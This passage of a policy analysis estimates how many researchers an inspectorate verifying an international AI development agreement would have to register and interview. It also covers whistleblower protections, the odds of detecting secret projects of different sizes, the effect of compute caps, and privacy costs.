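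Inspectors could also rank organizations by how soon they could reach the capability, much as the IAEA ranks a country's routes to a weapon, but the ranking would quickly go out of date as costs fell. A country usually shortens its route by building or buying something, which inspectors have a chance to notice. If costs fall 3.9-fold a year, an organization that can afford only a hundredth of the necessary training run is about 3.4 years away, or medium term on the IAEA's scale. It would become near term less than a year and a half later, even if it hired no one, bought no chips and kept the same budget.

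## Head counts and the workload of monitoring people

Besides ranking organizations, inspectors must decide how many people to register, which could be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of millions depending on the capability threshold. Fifty interviewers could question the technical staff of the top AI companies once a year, and 700 could do the same for everyone who attends the main research conferences. Monitoring a larger workforce is therefore expensive but possible. The shrinking size of projects is a worse problem, because a team of ten may be able to keep a secret from any number of interviewers, while a team of 200 probably couldn't.

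### From a few hundred people to tens of millions

Scher and colleagues give five head counts in the notes to their draft agreement. The smallest is for people critical to frontier development, whom they put in the hundreds. They describe this estimate as a common belief and cite Luan's remark that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget.

Baker and colleagues estimated the technical staff of top companies at about 5,000. They counted 2,708 names credited on six leading models, then raised the figure because Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable lists and other companies may also have suitable staff. The estimate may already be too low, because replacing the 1,135 names listed for Gemini 1.5 with the more than 3,000 listed for Gemini 2.5 raises the total for the same six developers to more than 4,500. But many of the people named may not be essential. Baker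 and colleagues counted 85 "core contributors" among the 287 people named for GPT-4, 222 of 529 for Llama 3, and 712 of 1,254 for the first Gemini models, which is about half of everyone named for the three.

The next estimate is that 70,000 people attend top AI conferences. This includes students and people who only apply AI to other fields, and it misses engineers who never attend. In a later paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure for researchers relevant to frontier AI.

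The last two counts are much rougher. Ten hardware companies together employ 896,000 people, which Scher and colleagues round to a million. More than half of them work for Samsung or Huawei, which also make phones, and the crucial chip researchers may number only a few thousand. The estimate for people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI is in the millions or tens of millions, based on the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the 4.8 million people who have taken a popular machine-learning course, and the world's 47 million professional software developers. This group is probably growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and reports that uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023, although one person can have many projects.

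### Skilled people outside the AI companies

None of these counts measures how many capable people work in places inspectors might overlook. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for such people in 403 IT consultancies with about 3.27 million employees. They scored LinkedIn profiles with keyword filters and language models, after testing both on 585 profiles that two people had rated by hand. They estimated that the firms employed 1,121 people with strong technical skills in machine-learning research, with an 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165. About four-fifths of these people worked at 81 of the firms.

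To test whether such people could do real work, the researchers gave eight firms, not all of them from that sample, a three-day research engineering task in mid-2025. Five earned at least a conditional recommendation. But even very competent firms preferred an outside senior researcher to set the direction, which suggests that their staff could join a team more easily than lead one.

The method is much better at estimating a total than at deciding who belongs on a register. It recognized 79 percent of qualified people and rejected 92.6 percent of the others. If an inspectorate applied it to all 3.27 million employees with the same error rates, it would find about 900 of the 1,121 and wrongly flag about 240,000 others. Only one flagged person in 270 would belong on the register. The method can also miss nearly everyone. With only keyword data, it estimated that nine of Anthropic's 2,000 employees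 were machine-learning researchers, a figure Schons and colleagues call implausibly low.

### Which group matches which threshold

The table roughly assigns Scher and colleagues' head counts to capability thresholds, which they don't do themselves, based on the teams that have reached different levels. It also shows how many interviewers an inspectorate would need to question everyone once a year if each interviewer held 100 interviews a year. That is about two a week, which leaves time for preparation, travel and following up on suspicious answers.

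| Group | Estimated size | Capability threshold it roughly matches | Interviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | One that nobody has reached | Fewer than 10 |
| Technical staff of top companies | 5,000 | The level of today's best models | 50 |
| Attendees of top conferences | 70,000 | An older level that still requires pre-training a large model | 700 |
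| Employees of hardware companies | 1 million | None directly, but relevant to rules on chips | 10,000 |
| People with basic AI knowledge | 10 million or more | One that a published recipe or cheap post-training can reach | At least 100,000 |

A fixed capability moves down this table as its compute requirement falls. When it moves from the staff of top companies to conference attendees, the inspectorate has to monitor 14 times as many people. Assuming the capable workforce grew as fast as the number of able organizations in the economic model, that increase would take just under four years if the compute requirement fell threefold each year, and about seven if it fell 1.6-fold. The inspectorate would have to hire 650 more interviewers in that time, which is more than twice the number of inspectors at the IAEA.

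Screening on that scale has a precedent. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked each person's background. But those people had taken jobs on a secret project, whereas most conference attendees would be registered only because of what they know. Interviewing the largest group is not feasible, so an agreement would have to control models and chips instead.

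### Interviews, employment tracking, auditors and whistleblowers

Under the draft agreement, whether a person is monitored depends partly on what they study. Article VIII restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. It exempts applications such as medical diagnosis. Countries may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish research that the agreement prohibits.

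Under Article IX, each country needs an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, explains the rules to them, and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related areas, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

Article X protects whistleblowers, including contractors, suppliers and public officials as well as employees. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them and requires countries to offer them and their families asylum. Credible information can lead to a challenge inspection, which requires the host country to open a suspected site within 24 hours. The United States and China must both approve each inspection, and any one country can face at most 20 a year.

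As the workforce grows, the costs of these measures rise at different rates. Each person added to the register requires another interview. Employment tracking also grows with the number of people, but checking a tax or payroll record costs far less than an interview. Inspectors could get some of the information for free from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which includes a database of company staff and a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. The cost of auditors depends on the number of organizations. American nuclear plants each have two resident inspectors, and at that ratio, 10 AI organizations would need 20 auditors and 300 would need 600. A whistleblower channel costs nearly the same to run for 70,000 people as for 5,000, though more people may send more tips to investigate.

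Rewards could make whistleblowing more attractive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and Scher puts its payments since 2010 at over $2 billion. A government running a secret AI project wouldn't pay a fine, so an agreement would need another way to fund rewards. Scher and colleagues also warn that rewards could look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

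A potential whistleblower also has to reach inspectors without the employer noticing. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. All visits would last the same length of time, so nobody would stand out by staying longer to report something. Employees could also check the company's declarations about their own work, and might reveal a contradiction without knowing of any violation. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so sending everyone would be impractical. A company that sent only its most relevant staff could lie about who they are, so inspectors would compare its list with publications and check whether each person knew what their job required.

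The draft's interviews are less private, because a researcher's home government may oversee them to prevent misconduct. Oversight would protect researchers from foreign pressure, but few people would report their government's secret project with one of its officials in the room. Private visits would work better against a dishonest government, though they would also give foreign officials more opportunity to seek commercial or military secrets.

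Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programs and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect them to be effective at checking a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a violator might need only a few loyal accomplices. Scher and Thiergart's view is easier to defend for a project that needs hundreds of people.

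### Detecting projects of different sizes

Suppose inspectors interview a random share *s* of the workforce each year, and each member of a secret project discloses it with probability *p* if interviewed. Any one member then gives the project away with probability *sp*, so by the earlier disclosure formula, the chance of detecting a project of *k* people is

1 − (1 − *sp*)^*k*.

The table shows this chance with *p* at 10 percent, an invented figure. The middle row uses the size of the team SK Telecom named for A.X K2.

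| People in the project | A tenth of the workforce interviewed | Half interviewed | Everyone interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 43 | 35% | 89% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |

Smaller project teams can weaken monitoring more than a larger workforce does. With a workforce of 5,000, five interviewers can interview a tenth of the people, which gives an 87 percent chance of finding a 200-person project. If the workforce grew to 70,000 and the inspectorate hired nobody, that chance would drop to 13 percent, but hiring another 65 interviewers would bring it back to 87 percent. If the workforce stayed at 5,000 and the project shrank to ten people, the chance would drop to 10 percent, and even interviewing all 5,000 people would raise it to only 65 percent.

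*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that models of IAEA safeguards aim for a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. To meet that standard for a ten-person project, inspectors would have to interview all ten members, and each would need to have a 21 percent chance of disclosing the project.

The formula leaves out factors that would help a violator. It assumes that every member is on the register, but an organizer could recruit people who aren't. It also assumes that *p* is the same for small and large projects, although small teams are easier to vet. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists keeping the organization small as a way to evade whistleblowing.

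Members of a project also don't decide independently whether to disclose. Fear or loyalty might keep everyone silent in half of all secret projects, while each member of the other half would disclose with a probability of 20 percent. The average would still be 10 percent, but the chance of detecting a 200-person project by interviewing a tenth of its workforce would fall from 87 to 49 percent. Repeating the interviews every year would do little to expose the silent half. There is also little evidence about what *p* should be. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that policymakers need to study why people report violations before they design a program.

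Other omissions make the estimates too low. Some people would report a violation without waiting for an interview. A project may also have many more accomplices than engineers. Baker and colleagues list officials, suppliers, data-center builders, and finance and procurement staff among those who might know. If ten engineers needed 20 such people (an invented figure), interviewing a tenth of the workforce would have a 26 percent chance of detecting the project, up from 10 percent. If training took less compute, many of these people would no longer be needed, since a team that can rent a few servers doesn't have to build a data center.

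More interviews also produce more false leads. If interviewers wrongly became suspicious in 1 percent of cases, 7,000 interviews a year would lead to 70 needless investigations. The draft would allow only 40 challenge inspections a year in the United States and China combined, so inspectors would have to resolve most suspicions some other way.

### Does coverage have to grow?

Coverage would grow more slowly if an agreement could slow the fall in compute requirements, but limiting chips alone probably wouldn't be enough. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett identified 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips, and about half under a limit on total operations equal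 to the compute used to train GPT-2.

The Transformer was one of the advances that took the least compute to develop. Its inventors used eight older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. A cap would have hindered ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, more because testing it took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, even though it took few operations.

Counting innovations measures lost progress only crudely, because a single innovation like the Transformer may be worth more than dozens of smaller improvements. The original papers also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so Barnett's figures may understate the compute the innovations needed. But researchers under a cap would use their chips more carefully and look for methods that need fewer of them. Barnett's study also excludes post-training and the secret methods of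 closed laboratories.

A cap might have more effect in the future. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the median innovation in this group would use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. The draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would then block a typical experiment of this kind, although about two-thirds of the innovations in Barnett's study would have fit within it.

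As a rough illustration, suppose a cap prevents half of all progress, so the compute requirement falls 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. With the economic model's other assumptions unchanged, the number of organizations able to reach the capability would grow from ten to about 75 in five years instead of to 300, so the register would still have to grow quickly.

A successful ban on research could do much more. Suppose it cut research effort to 5 percent of the earlier level, which is within the range Scher guesses, and progress slowed in proportion. The compute requirement would then fall only about 5 percent a year. If hardware also stopped getting cheaper, the number of organizations able to reach the capability would grow about 3 percent a year. This is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first, and existing secret methods would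 continue to leak. But it shows that monitoring coverage doesn't have to grow rapidly if the ban works.

The two groups that Article IX covers would also change in size differently. After the agreement, the number of people who have done restricted research can't rise unless someone breaks the rules, and it will fall as they retire or die. The number working in related areas could keep growing as more companies adopt AI. An inspectorate could therefore interview the former researchers for decades without adding staff. It would need to expand mainly if falling compute requirements let people in related fields reach the capability without experienced help.

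### Tiers, sampling and automated review

Inspectors could save effort by interviewing the most important people more often than the rest. For example, they could question 300 leading researchers four times a year, the 5,000 technical staff once, and 5 percent of the 70,000 conference attendees. That would take 9,700 interviews and 97 interviewers instead of 700. But it would give a violator a reason to recruit from the least watched tier. A project of ten ordinary conference attendees would have only a 5 percent chance of discovery, compared with 65 percent for a project of ten technical staff. Interviewing by tier is therefore safest while the capability still requires rare experience.

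The chance of finding a project also depends on how inspectors choose their sample. Visiting a tenth of organizations and interviewing everyone there would save travel, but the chance of finding any one project would be at most 10 percent, even if it had 200 members. Spreading the same number of interviews across all organizations would raise the chance of finding a 200-member project to 87 percent. For a ten-person project, the choice makes little difference.

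National agencies could handle routine employment checks, since they already have tax records and speak the language. But an agency might protect its own government's secret project, so Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country issue warrants to search homes, files and computers. Foreign intelligence services could look for violations without the host's help. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Countries with weak services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

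For declared organizations, Scher expects automated methods to work best. An AI system could review code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only signs of banned work to inspectors. This would mainly require compute, so the inspectorate could cover more employees without hiring interviewers at the same rate. But inspectors would have to make sure the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Companies could also have at least five employees from different divisions certify that no banned research was under way. Certification would cost little, though Scher doubts it would stop a skilled violator. None of these methods would detect a small team working outside the declared organizations.

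### Privacy and ordinary research

Scher's list of 28 possible measures includes some far more intrusive than an annual interview. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work computers, require researchers to work in secure rooms without personal devices, run sting operations, or use lie detectors. The CIA and the National Security Agency give all their employees polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher warns that bad actors could use some measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and considers whistleblower programs among the least risky.

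Ordinary research could suffer even if inspectors were honest. Scientists in high-risk fields might have to register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. Automated review could be much faster than the committees that now approve medical trials, but computer scientists, who often share code while still working on it, would have to change that practice. A broad register would extend such rules to many people whose work the agreement permits. Screening errors like those in the consultancy study would add to this unnecessary burden, since most of the people flagged would have no relevant skill.

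Giving inspectors more information also puts more secrets at risk. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that each additional assurance may expose something strategically valuable, while limits on exposure leave doubts that opponents of an agreement can use to demand still more assurances. Better AI analysis increases the risk because it can infer unrelated secrets from the same data. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to agreed questions, which would protect trade secrets but might keep an interviewer from following up on an odd answer.

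Paying people to do permitted work would be less intrusive. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, helped keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for both employment tracking and incentives. At $300,000 a year each (an invented figure), supporting 5,000 AI researchers would cost $1.5 billion a year, and supporting 70,000 would cost $21 billion. This option therefore also becomes much harder to afford once training needs so little compute that the wider field can reach the capability.
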